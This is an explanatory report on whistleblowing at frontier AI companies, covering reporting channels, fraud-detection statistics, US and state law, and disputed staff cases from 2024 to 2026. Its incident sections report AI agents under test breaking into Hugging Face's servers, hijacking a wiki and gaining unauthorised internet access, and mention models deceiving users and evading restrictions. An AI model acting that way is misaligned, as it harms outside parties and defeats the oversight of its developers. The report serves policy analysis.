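# Whistleblowing in AI development: why reporting channels fail and what institutions would make them work

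## What whistleblowing is and what a working channel requires

Whistleblowing is when someone with inside knowledge of an organisation reports wrongdoing or danger there to a person or body that might act on it. Finance, aviation and nuclear power have had whistleblowing laws for decades, but whistleblowing is newer in artificial intelligence. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, train the most capable AI models, and their employees are often the first to learn that a model behaves dangerously or that a safety test went badly. Whether anyone acts on an employee's warning depends on where the employee can take it, how it is handled there, and what the employer is free to do in response.

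Katyal (2018), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a scholarly definition of whistleblowing as the disclosure by a current or former member of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to someone who may be able to act. By including immoral and illegitimate practices, this definition is broader than many statutes, which cover only illegal acts, or illegal acts plus some serious dangers. A person can therefore be a whistleblower in the ordinary sense and have no legal protection. Lawyers call a report a protected disclosure when the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it. Retaliation is any disadvantage the employer imposes because of the report, from dismissal to lost shares in the company.

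*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three destinations for a report: the employer, through an internal channel such as a manager, a hotline or the board; a public authority, or recipient body, such as a regulator or an attorney general; and the public, usually through the press.

Most people first report a concern inside their organization. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveys its members every two years about fraud cases they have investigated. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026*, direct supervisors were the most common first contact among whistleblowers who went to a person instead of a formal hotline, at 32%. Whistleblowers are more likely to go to outside authorities first when the suspect is powerful. In ACFE's 2016 *Report to the Nations*, 7.4% of whistleblowers went first to law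 enforcement or a regulator, but 20.4% did so when the suspect was an executive or upper manager. AI employees may well face the same choice, since executives usually decide whether to train or release a model.

Leaking is one of three activities that are easily confused with whistleblowing. A leak is any unauthorised release of confidential information, even if it reveals no wrongdoing, as when someone discloses an unannounced product. Some leaks are also whistleblowing, but legal protection depends on how and to whom the information is disclosed. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, as Katyal explains, an employee who gives a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law, has immunity from trade secret liability. This immunity does not cover giving the same document to a journalist.

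Ordinary internal dissent is disagreement about a decision. An engineer who argues that a launch should wait a month may lose the argument without anyone having done wrong. Whistleblowing is reporting that something dangerous or improper is going on and expecting somebody to deal with it. The distinction is harder to draw in AI companies, because safety researchers and red-teamers (staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses) raise such concerns as their daily work. Ganz and Koch (2026) warn in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that an employer can argue these people were "merely doing their job" and so deserve no protection.

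California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that require companies to report incidents, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) gives examples of the behaviour that raised the question of disclosure, such as models trying to deceive users, evade restrictions on their use or get into other computer systems. Incident reports cover events that have already happened, but a whistleblower can speak about one that hasn't happened yet. A whistleblower is also the person most likely to reveal that a company filed no report or filed a false one.

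### Why outsiders need insiders

Much of what a regulator would want to know about an AI model exists only inside the company that built it. The company trains the model on computers it controls, tests it, and may use it internally before releasing it to customers. Each stage leaves records that outsiders have no routine way to read. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, including safety practices and pre-deployment testing. Companies publish some of this information, but they choose which parts.

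Government has its own weaknesses. Wilson and colleagues point to the shortage of technically qualified people in public agencies, the rapid growth of AI capabilities, and the mistrust between Washington and Silicon Valley. An employee who saw a test fail can tell an agency that the test took place, which records to ask for and whom to question. This information is hard to get any other way, and getting it from an employee takes few resources.

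Another reason is legal. Inspectors look for breaches of rules, and no rules yet exist for many of the harms that worry AI researchers. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) make this point in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* about the employees who signed an open letter in June 2024. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking, but what these employees feared was not illegal. For now, noticing such dangers falls mostly to the people who work close to them.

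Insider reports are still not enough on their own, because each insider sees only part of the company. Wilson and colleagues describe Boeing whistleblowers who had each observed safety hazards but did not know of one another, so none could describe the whole problem. Insiders can also be wrong, especially about risks on which experts disagree. Bommasani and colleagues therefore group whistleblower protection with third-party evaluation and public disclosure as ways to provide transparency, and treat adverse event reporting separately.

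### How much insiders catch

Advocates often support the case for whistleblowing with a statistic about fraud detection. Ganz and Koch write that whistleblower protections surface 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. They cite Katyal, who wrote that nearly 40% of initial detections came from "employee tips", 16.5% from internal audits and 13.4% from management review. Katyal's source was a 2017 *San Francisco Chronicle* article. All three numbers match ACFE's 2016 survey, evidently their original source.

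But ACFE counted tips from anyone. Tips led to the first detection in 39.1% of cases, and employees gave 51.5% of the tips, so employee tips account for about 20% of cases. Another 14% of tips were anonymous, and some of those presumably came from staff. If all of them did, the employee share would reach about 26% of cases. Customers, vendors and other outsiders gave much of the rest. The policy guide, or a source between it and the survey, changed "tips" to "employee tips" and then presented the figure as an effect of whistleblower protections, which the survey did not measure.

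*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) found a similar pattern in corporate frauds in the United States. Employees revealed 19% of them, ahead of industry regulators (16%), auditors and the media (14% each) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets (6%).

| Source | All tips | Employees | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
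| ACFE, 2016 | 39.1% | about 20% | 16.5% (internal) |
| ACFE, 2026 | 43% | about 24% | 15% (internal) |
| Dyck and colleagues, 2007 | no comparable figure | 19% | 14% |

*Share of detected fraud cases. The ACFE employee figures multiply the share of cases found through tips by the share of tips that came from employees, and leave out anonymous tips.*

The defensible figure for employees is therefore about a fifth to a quarter of detected fraud. For the 2026 edition, ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest case they had investigated since January 2024, and kept only the 2,402 completed investigations with a reasonably certain culprit. Undetected frauds are missing from the denominator, and no one knows how many there were.

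A bigger difficulty in applying the number to AI is that ACFE's cases are frauds by people against their own employers, mostly theft or misuse of assets. The employer is the victim and usually wants to know, whereas an AI employee who reports that the company is training something dangerous is accusing the people who set their pay. The frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied are closer in this respect, but investigators could still establish what had happened from past transactions. A warning that a model might help someone build a weapon concerns a probability, and two competent people can read the same test results differently. The fraud studies make it plausible that insiders will catch things that official monitors miss, but they don't support any percentage for AI.

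In the 2016 survey, organisations with a reporting hotline detected 47.3% of their cases through tips, compared with 28.2% at organisations without one. Size probably explains part of that gap, since larger organisations were much more likely to have hotlines and may differ in other ways too. Still, the gap is consistent with the expectation that people report more when they have somewhere to report to.

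### Five conditions

A working whistleblowing channel needs more than a hotline. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined whistleblowing cases in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and concluded that programmes will work better if they protect and reward whistleblowers, allow anonymity, offer advice before people report, and have enough staff and money. Thirty cases cannot show how much each feature contributes, and they leave out people who kept silent, but they help show where an employee's warning can get lost before it leads to a decision. A mature channel has to meet five conditions.

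1. The law protects the warning. An employee who cannot tell in advance whether a report qualifies has good reason to say nothing. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, fell short here when late amendments narrowed the group of people it covers, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

2. A competent body receives it. Ganz and Koch would require any agency that takes AI disclosures to have technical AI expertise, or ready access to it. In July 2024 OpenAI employees had to frame their complaint as a matter of securities law, Wilson and colleagues recount, which put it before a regulator whose business is protecting investors.

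3. That body can check it. Reading a model's code seldom reveals what the model will do, as Katyal notes; an examiner has to feed it data and watch. The voting-machine maker Diebold pulled out of North Carolina altogether when a state law, in a dispute that began in 2005, would have required it to deposit its source code with an agent approved by election officials.

4. The reporter is safe. That means pay, shares, career and, for many foreign staff, the right to stay in the country, and it means getting a remedy while it can still help. The federal workplace safety agency took nearly four years over an investigation that the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett had triggered, according to Wilson and colleagues.

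5. Someone has the power to act. A recipient may believe every word of a report and still have no order it can give. When Wilson and colleagues wrote in June 2025, no US law specifically governed the development of dangerous AI, so an agency convinced by such a warning had no specific rule to enforce.

A warning has to meet all five conditions, so a channel is weaker than any one of its parts. If, for illustration, each condition held four times in five, independently of the others, only about a third of warnings would get through. In practice the conditions affect one another, and failure to act on warnings discourages people from raising them. Ganz and Koch call the belief that nothing will be done the primary deterrent to whistleblowing.

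### The American patchwork

Most of the leading AI companies are American, and the United States has no single whistleblower law for the private sector. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular industries and kinds of misconduct. Wilson and colleagues list protections for workers in aviation, food safety, environmental protection, nuclear power and mining. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Dodd-Frank Act cover reports of securities violations and related financial wrongdoing in any industry. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers federal employees, and Katyal counted whistleblower provisions in more than fifty other federal statutes. Employees of federal contractors can report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", though *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cautions that such a danger may be hard to prove for AI.

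State law fills some of the gaps. Forty-four states recognise a "public policy exception", which stops an employer from dismissing someone for a disclosure in the public interest. But Wilson and colleagues found that courts have wanted the employee to identify a specific statute the employer broke. No federal law is dedicated to AI workers, and in August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to widen the proposals before it. An airline mechanic who reports a safety violation can rely on an aviation statute, but an engineer at a privately held AI company who reports a dangerous model has to work out which state's law applies, whether the danger breaks any existing rule, and whether the company might have misled its investors about it.

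## What happened when AI company staff raised concerns, 2024 to 2026

Employees were publicly challenging AI companies well before 2024. Google staff protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage with AI, and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. Few cases from 2024 to 2026 are public, and most come from OpenAI. The five conditions help identify where each warning stalled, though in several cases the company and the employee disagree about whether there was a warning at all.

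### Daniel Kokotajlo's exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he thought the company was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and was not ready for it. His worries began before November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon rehired him. Three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats that month.

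OpenAI asked a departing employee to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticizing the company. According to Sayidali and colleagues, refusing put at risk nearly $2 million of vested equity, stock he had already earned. He refused because he wanted to stay free to speak later, though he was not yet reporting a danger and did not need to allege a crime. No public body was involved. OpenAI backed down after journalists published the terms, and Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

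Staff could not raise concerns safely, and the law did little to protect them. The threat of retaliation could keep people quiet without being carried out, because anyone who signed the agreement had promised not to criticise the company. Outsiders cannot know what those people would have said.

Kokotajlo later made one claim that others could check, telling *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied this and then reversed its denial, as Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, noted in a letter to Altman.

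### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. They complained that confidentiality agreements left them free to raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring the problem. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

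- to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and never to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity;
- to create a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with a qualified independent organisation;
- to let staff discuss risks openly, including in public, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

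The demand about confidential information goes furthest, because it would let employees judge when the other routes had failed. A company could reasonably fear that some staff would decide this too early. The signatories answered, in effect, that the company could prevent this by building the other routes.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It had announced the committee, which included many OpenAI directors, the week before. Neither gives staff a route to a regulator or an independent organisation. In July, senators including Brian Schatz asked OpenAI to describe its non-retaliation policies and say who receives reports made through its channels.

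All the OpenAI signatories who gave their names had already left the company, so it had little power over them. They published their warning because no agency was responsible for receiving it.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 OpenAI insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the company's contracts with staff. According to *The Washington Post*, they alleged that the contracts required staff to get OpenAI's permission before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any whistleblower award. SEC rules forbid contracts that impede reports to the agency. This is the only public case from 2024 to 2026 in which insiders are known to have alleged a breach of a particular law, and the alleged breach concerned the contracts rather than OpenAI's models.

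OpenAI responded that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley gave Altman until the 15th to provide records of changes to the agreements, employees' requests to make disclosures, and any SEC investigation, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

No SEC action against OpenAI over the agreements appears to have become public since. The SEC seldom comments on its inquiries, so it may have closed an investigation, still be conducting one, or never have opened one. The complainants stayed anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell whether they faced retaliation. On paper this channel was the best of any, because the law protected the report and the SEC could impose fines. But the SEC could act only on the agreements that restricted what engineers could say, and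 it had no particular expertise in the concerns they wanted to raise.

### The executive dismissed in January 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive. In the preceding weeks, according to Sayidali and colleagues, she had objected internally to the launch of an "adult mode" and raised concerns about child safety. There is no public sign that she alleged a crime or went to a regulator, and no public account of how executives responded. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that the dismissal was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. She denies the allegation.

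The timing is weaker evidence against OpenAI than it seems, because raising objections is part of a safety executive's job. If someone raises a concern every month, any dismissal will come within a month of one, whatever the reason. Better evidence would be when the discrimination complaint arrived, who decided to dismiss her, and how OpenAI treated other managers accused of the same thing. OpenAI has that evidence, but it isn't public. As far as anyone has reported, no outside body has examined it, so the condition that somebody can check was clearly not met. If her account is right, the condition that the reporter is safe was not met either.

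### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The companies disclosed this themselves, rather than an insider. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. Both dates appear in a letter to OpenAI from Greg Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas.

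The five-day delay does not prove concealment. Casar inferred from the two companies' statements that the intrusion happened several days before OpenAI noticed it, and tracing an attack back to one's own models may take time. The disclosures of the next two months are stronger evidence, because so many of them came from people other than OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Who made it public | What |
|---|---|---|
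| 16 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible |
| 4 August | UK AI Security Institute, a government body | Two unsanctioned actions by agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during cybersecurity tests |
| Late August | METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in | A detailed report on the Hugging Face incident |
| 31 August | OpenAI, replying to Congress | A footnote on "earlier training and evaluation activities" in May and June, without a count |
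| Early September | Outside investigators and Reuters | OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki |
| Late September | *The New York Times* | Incidents involving an Australian Medicare site and US government websites |

OpenAI had kept at least one of these incidents quiet for weeks, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026). The three write as advocates for whistleblowers, but the sequence of dates supports them. Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

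Members of Congress who asked OpenAI for information also got little. On 2 September the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) called OpenAI's reply insufficient and noted that the company had not released its logs. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) listed the information still missing, including how often OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised internet access from training or test environments, and how often in the past year a model in internal use had overstepped its bounds. A week later, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures.

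Staff had raised the alarm, but only inside the company. Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account is third-hand: *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes it from a later congressional letter, which relies on *The New York Times*. OpenAI's reply of 31 August did not mention the warnings. If the account is accurate, this is the most instructive of the cases, because the employees gave a specific, early warning that later events bore out. The executives understood the subject, could check the claim in an afternoon and had the power to slow the tests, but they also had a launch date to meet. There was no outside body that had the same powers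 and was free of that deadline.

The public heard about the breach because the victim, Hugging Face, could read its own servers' records. If the agents had escaped without entering anyone else's systems, only OpenAI could have disclosed the escape. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, observes that labs still choose which of their safety failures become public. The Hugging Face breach was a partial exception, but the public can't rely on every failure having an outside victim who can detect it.

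### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months as a researcher. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he gave up his equity. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that the people developing AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives by racing each other. His case is nearer to dissent than to whistleblowing in the strict sense, because he went straight to the public and did not allege a breach of law or describe a particular incident.

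He was also not revealing a secret. Two researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him within days, and Anthropic warned of "existential risks to humanity" in its filing for a stock-market listing.

Yet Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported that the response was broader than the response to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff. Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session. Senator Ted Cruz, whose committee oversees the department that houses the government's AI safety researchers, said he was working on a bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar promised legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. They introduced it that month, but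 it has not become law. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI.

But the House had only four working days left before the November election, and its Republican leaders gave no sign of hurrying. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. A claim as general as Coxon's gives a sceptical legislator no test results or logs to check.

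New York City moved faster. City Council Speaker Julie Menin invited AI whistleblowers to a hearing on 5 October, and Coxon testified. Turner, who had worked at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo were also expected to appear. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, and the council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which had not replied, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Menin also sponsored a bill to give whistleblowers part of the fines that result from their reports. A city council can make companies answer questions in public, but its authority over how they train models elsewhere is doubtful. Coxon's warning also reached Congress, which has that authority but had not used it.

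### The three dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR during its audit of the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had worked on the same investigation and was trying to arrange commitments between AI companies to keep their models monitorable, so that people can still follow a model's written reasoning and catch it planning something harmful. Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

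On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. They urged OpenAI to let outside auditors in as it had promised, to preserve monitorability, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They did not allege that OpenAI had broken a law. OpenAI answered on X the next day.

| | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
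|---|---|---|
| Why OpenAI fired them | An investigation found that they had broken policies on sensitive information; a breach of trust and a pattern of misconduct | Balesni believes it was for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests |
| The rules at the time | Clear | Still taking shape during an investigation without precedent |
| Connection with safety concerns | None | Colleagues are now afraid to speak up or to work with outsiders |
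| Korbak | No public detail | OpenAI told him, orally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was his job |
| Balesni | No public detail | OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups; he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details |
| Wang | No public detail | OpenAI told her the reason was access to an executive's email; she had been given it for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message by accident |

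OpenAI's statements come from ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Forlini adds that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

The two accounts agree more than the dispute suggests. By their own description, Korbak and Balesni talked a great deal to people outside the company, and Wang opened an email that was not meant for her. It is unclear whether a rule forbade this at the time and whether OpenAI would have fired someone else for it. OpenAI could help settle the first question by publishing the policies and their dates, but it has not. The researchers have given a fuller account, but it is only their side. They deny leaking the story about the monitorability of OpenAI's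 GPT-6 Astra model that *The Information* ran on 1 September, and say nobody at OpenAI ever asked them about a board-level memo they were rumoured to have shared.

Later in October, OpenAI was reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. People use disappearing messages to hide leaks, but also out of ordinary caution. Since the messages are gone, it may be impossible for OpenAI to prove what they contained or for the researchers to prove they were harmless. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

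OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier, after it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, recounts that he had sent the board a memo about weak protection against espionage, and that he says he received an official warning for doing so. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal. As in the later dispute, the reason at issue was the handling of information. Safety staff can seldom do their work without discussing it, so a company that looks hard enough will often find some breach. A real breach does not show whether a firing was retaliatory.

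On 29 October twenty House Democrats led by Casar wrote to Altman about what they called "apparent whistleblowers", Constantin reports. They asked 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They requested answers by 13 November but, as members of the minority party, cannot compel them. Coverage up to the end of October mentions no lawsuit or agency complaint by any of the three. One of the fears the three had has not come true so far, as in mid-November OpenAI named METR among four outside assessors that will work inside the company.

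If the researchers' account is accurate, reporting was again unsafe for the people who did it. Their legal protection was also doubtful for the reason Ganz and Koch give, because the researchers describe their outside contacts as part of their job. OpenAI's account is that nobody blew a whistle and the company enforced its rules. A recipient body with access to the investigation file could have determined which account was correct, but none was involved.

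### What a few disputed cases can prove

Part of this record is settled, whatever anyone's motives were. Documents and OpenAI's own conduct show that the company used exit agreements that put departing staff's earned equity at risk, and that it backed down when the agreements became public.

Whether a dismissal was retaliation depends on the employer's motives, which outsiders cannot establish from the January and October cases. Those cases also cannot show how common retaliation is. Measuring that would require knowing how many employees raised concerns, how many of them lost their jobs, and how often comparable colleagues who kept quiet lost theirs. No AI company publishes these figures. Some evidence against retaliation is that employees have spoken publicly about risk while still employed. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public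 appeal of July 2026 for the means to slow AI development, and Hubinger and Marks endorsed Coxon's warning while working at Anthropic. One reading is that companies tolerate general statements about risk but react when employees pass on specific information. The cases fit that pattern but are too few to confirm it. If it holds, it is a problem for regulators, who need specific information.

It is also hard to tell why so many of the cases involve OpenAI. Its management may treat critics worse than other companies do, its staff may be more willing to speak up, or journalists may be more interested in what they say.

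The cases provide almost no evidence about concerns that employees never raised. The three researchers say their former colleagues are afraid, and Kokotajlo spoke in 2024 of a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research on AGI risks, but all of them had already left on bad terms. An anonymous survey of current staff would be better evidence. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether a company has no public cases because its employees aren't afraid or because none of them is willing to go first.

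## Deciding which warnings and which people the law protects

Few of the AI company insiders who spoke up between 2024 and 2026 accused their employer of breaking a law. Whether the law protects warnings like theirs depends on the threshold legislators set for how serious the reported matter must be, and on whom they allow to report it. Employees have to satisfy both rules and need to know whether they do before reporting, when nobody can be sure how a court would apply the rules.

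### Three thresholds

American legislators have used three thresholds for warnings about AI:

- a violation of law, where the reporter must believe that the company has broken an existing rule;
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a rule;
- a catastrophic risk, which also requires no broken rule but sets a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage.

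*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), gives two examples of how the choice of threshold affects who is protected. In the first, safety tests find that a model, with a little manipulation, gives very effective help to someone making a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway. If no rule forbids the release, a law limited to violations does not protect a tester who tells the government, but a danger standard or California's catastrophic-risk standard could. In the second, the model gives equally good advice on conventional explosives and how to use them in terrorist attacks. The danger standard still protects the tester, but California's does not, because conventional explosives are not on its list of qualifying causes.

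Most of these laws add a rule about what the reporter must believe. Under a reasonable belief standard, a reporter keeps the protection even if a later investigation finds no danger, as long as a person with similar expertise could have believed there was one, given the facts available at the time of the report.

### California's two laws

California law matters most because most developers of frontier models have their headquarters there. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation. They can report to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies two gaps that affect AI companies in particular. The section doesn't cover contractors, whom these companies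 often hire for red-teaming and safety evaluations, or dangers that break no law.

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, partly fills the second gap. It protects some employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, provided that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

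- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Each part of this definition excludes some serious warnings. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths is too small to qualify. A model that might kill hundreds of people separately, over several months, may not meet the single-incident test. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out does not count at any scale. The danger being reported must also be specific and substantial, in addition to resulting from a catastrophic risk.

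The group of people who can use this clause is also small. The pending bill protected contractors as well as employees and set a casualty threshold of 100 people. The final law lowered the threshold to 50 but dropped contractors, and it limited catastrophic-risk reports to "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell criticised this late narrowing.

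It is unclear exactly which employees the law covers. One kind of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, if this leads to injury or loss of property. A broad reading would therefore cover everyone in information security, because they are responsible for addressing the risk of such an incident, while a narrow reading would cover only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the broad language probably covers most staff whose work relates to safety, but expects that a court may have to decide. An engineer on another team who sees the failed test can't safely assume they are covered.

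SB 53 may help whistleblowers more through the duties it places on developers than through its own whistleblower protections. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Breaking any of these duties violates the law, so any employee can report it under section 1102.5, whatever their job. For example, a software engineer who cannot report a catastrophic risk can still report that the company skipped a test its framework promised. Vague frameworks therefore hurt whistleblowers as well as regulators, because they contain fewer commitments that staff can report a company for breaking.

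These duties apply only to companies above certain thresholds. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026 LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. A single model above that threshold brings a company under the law, so Anthropic could still be covered. But computing power is becoming a poor guide to which companies have dangerous models, and employees may not know whether their employer meets the threshold.

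### New York and Illinois

New York already has a broader rule that isn't specific to AI. Section 740 of its Labor Law, which the state widened in 2022, protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers current and former employees, as well as individual independent contractors who work for the business and are not themselves employers. Before going to a public body, a person must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer. Exceptions include cases where the danger is imminent and serious, or where the person reasonably believes the employer would destroy evidence.

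New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no whistleblower clause, but it creates new duties for developers, such as reporting incidents, and section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects insiders who report breaches of those duties.

Illinois also protects reports of danger in every industry. Its general Whistleblower Act requires an employee to have a "good faith belief" that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", as LawAI quotes it. Good faith is easier to show than reasonable belief, because an honest mistake can qualify even if a careful colleague would not have made it. Whether a contractor counts as an employee depends on how independent the contractor's work is in practice. A company that fails to report an incident violates the state's frontier AI law, and the failure may also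 be a sign of danger.

The danger standard already applies to AI companies with staff in New York or Illinois, though legislators writing AI laws have tended to treat it as a bold addition.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has come closest to a law for AI workers with the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced on 15 May 2025. The Senate referred it to the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, and it has not become law. Its sponsors were responding partly to restrictive exit and nondisclosure agreements at AI companies, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a release from Senator Chris Coons' office. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and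 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, would lead a House version.

The proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It protects reports of an "AI violation", which can be an AI-related violation of federal law or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of casualties for such a danger. It also protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI, with no harm threshold.

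The bill protects people who disclose a failure to respond to a danger. This is a little narrower than protecting reports of the danger itself, which is how summaries usually describe the bill, including the one by Sayidali and colleagues. If a tester finds a hazard on Monday and calls a federal agency on Tuesday, the company could argue that it had not had time to respond. The reasonable belief standard reduces this risk, since the tester only has to reasonably believe that the response was inadequate. Still, it would be simpler to protect reports of the danger itself.

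Trade secret law creates another difficulty. The bill protects a "lawful act" of providing information, but the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity only for reports of suspected violations of law. An employee who gives an agency confidential test results about a danger that breaks no rule may fall outside that immunity, and the company could argue that the disclosure was not lawful. A court might well reject this argument, given the bill's purpose, but one sentence extending the immunity to reports of such dangers would settle the question.

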